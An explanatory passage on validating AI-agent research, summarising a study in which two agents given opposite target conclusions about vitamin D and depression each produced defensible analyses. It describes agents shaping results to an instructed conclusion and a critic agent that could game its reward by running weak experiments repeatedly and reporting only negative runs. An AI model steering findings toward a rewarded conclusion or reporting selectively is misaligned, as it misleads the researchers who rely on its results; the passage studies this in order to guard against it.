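Validation also requires looking for ways a claim could be wrong. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite instructions. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both could use only defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first agent reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression scale for each additional 10 units of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second reported essentially no change.

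The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate. On the same scale, the interval runs from a drop of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060. The second analysis was inconclusive and looked negative only because of how it was presented. If the reward had depended on the stated conclusion, both agents could have earned it from the same data.

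Fa and Culjak propose that a result should count as complete only when it comes with the best available attempt to refute it. They argue that because agents have made analysis nearly effortless, attempts at refutation are nearly effortless too. Further analysis of the same data cannot settle every question, so Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments that distinguish between rival explanations. A machine learning agent can usually run such experiments itself.

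Developers could reward a second agent for refuting the first agent's claims, but this critic would have an incentive to produce weak negative results. Even if the filter works, a single run of B comes out negative 40 percent of the time, so a critic that runs B three times will get at least one negative result 78 percent of the time. The critic's experiments therefore need the same power checks and positive controls as the experiments behind the original claims, and the critic should have to report every run.
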